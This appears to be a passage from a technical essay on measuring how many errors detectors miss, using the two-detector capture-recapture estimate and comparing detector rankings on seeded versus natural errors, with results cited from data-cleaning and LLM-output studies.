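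### Estimating misses with two detectors

Two detectors can provide a rough estimate of the missed errors without an audit of accepted outputs. Suppose detector A finds 60 real errors and detector B finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. B found 40 of A's 60 errors, or two thirds. If B also finds two thirds of all errors, its 50 must be two thirds of the total, so there are 75 errors. As a formula, the estimated total is

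N = ab / c

where a and b are the numbers of errors that each detector found and c is the number that both found. Together the two detectors found 70 different errors, so about five remain, and A's estimated detection rate is 60/75, or 80%. Somebody has to confirm the flagged errors first, because false alarms would distort the counts.

The estimate is right only if B is no more likely to catch an error that A caught than one that A missed. This assumption fails when both detectors miss the same kinds of errors. Suppose both check only arithmetic, so they miss consistent errors, like the one in copy D, in another 50 invoices. The true total is then 125 and A's detection rate is 48%, but the formula still gives 75 errors and a rate of 80%.

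Detectors that specialise in different errors make the estimate too high instead. If A and B had only 10 errors in common, the formula would estimate 300 errors in total, even if the 100 distinct errors they found were the only ones.

A tester can check the assumption on seeded errors, because their true number is known. In the earlier example with 100 changed invoices, detector A caught 60, detector B caught 50, and both caught 45 of the same ones. The formula therefore estimates 67 errors, a third too few. If the two detectors also tend to miss the same natural errors, the estimate for those will be too low as well. An audit of accepted outputs avoids this problem if its oracle is independent.

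### Do detectors rank the same on seeded and natural errors?

A seeded test can be useful even if its detection rates are wrong, because a company choosing between detectors mainly needs to know which one is better. To find out whether a proxy ranks detectors correctly, researchers could run the same detectors on seeded errors, near-miss programs and natural errors, and compare the three rankings. They should set every detector to the same false alarm rate.

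The test needs more than two or three detectors. The probability that two rankings agree by chance is one in two with two detectors, one in six with three, and one in 120 with five.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, made part of this comparison for errors in data tables. They trained a language model on labelled real errors to insert similar ones into clean tables, then ran three existing detectors on both the real and the inserted errors. The table shows the detection rates for two of the four data sets.

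| Data set | Detector | Inserted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Raha | 85% | 94% |
| Flight | Holistic | 78% | 83% |
| Flight | Horizon | 54% | 80% |
| Company | Raha | 94% | 73% |
| Company | Horizon | 83% | 36% |
| Company | Holistic | 2% | 1% |

The detectors ranked in the same order by detection rate on inserted and real errors in all four data sets, although only two detectors finished on one of them. The rates themselves were much less reliable. Inserted errors greatly overstated Horizon's detection rate on the Company data and greatly understated it on the Flight data, so no single correction would fix both.

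This is encouraging for choosing a detector, but the test conditions were favourable. The language model had learned from real errors, including some in the Flight data, whereas testers often write their rules by hand. Most differences between detectors were also large, which makes a ranking easy to reproduce. The false alarm rates were not matched, and the errors included missing values and wrong formats as well as wrong numbers.

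Li, Guo and colleagues compared OptArgus, which divides the checking among several specialised agents, with a single-step detector on the output of language models. OptArgus did better on both inserted and natural errors. On inserted errors, its first diagnosis named the right category in 76.7% of cases, compared with 72.3% for the single-step detector. On natural errors, its combined score was 0.617, compared with 0.521. This agreement is weak evidence that inserted errors are a good proxy for natural ones, because there were only two detectors and the two kinds of error were measured differently. In image restoration, *HalluGen* (2025) reports that a detector of false details had an AUROC of 0.91 and 0.77 on two kinds of synthetic error and 0.73 on real ones.

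None of these three studies includes near-miss programs, so they can't show whether a detector that does well on contest submissions, most of which fail only on rare inputs, also does well on misread quantities or wrong tax rates.

A company that audits its own outputs can run part of the ranking test with little extra work. The audit produces a set of natural errors with known true values, including some that the current detector missed. The company can run each new detector on this set and on its seeded errors, then check whether the detectors rank in the same order on both. The set will be small at first, but each audit adds to it.
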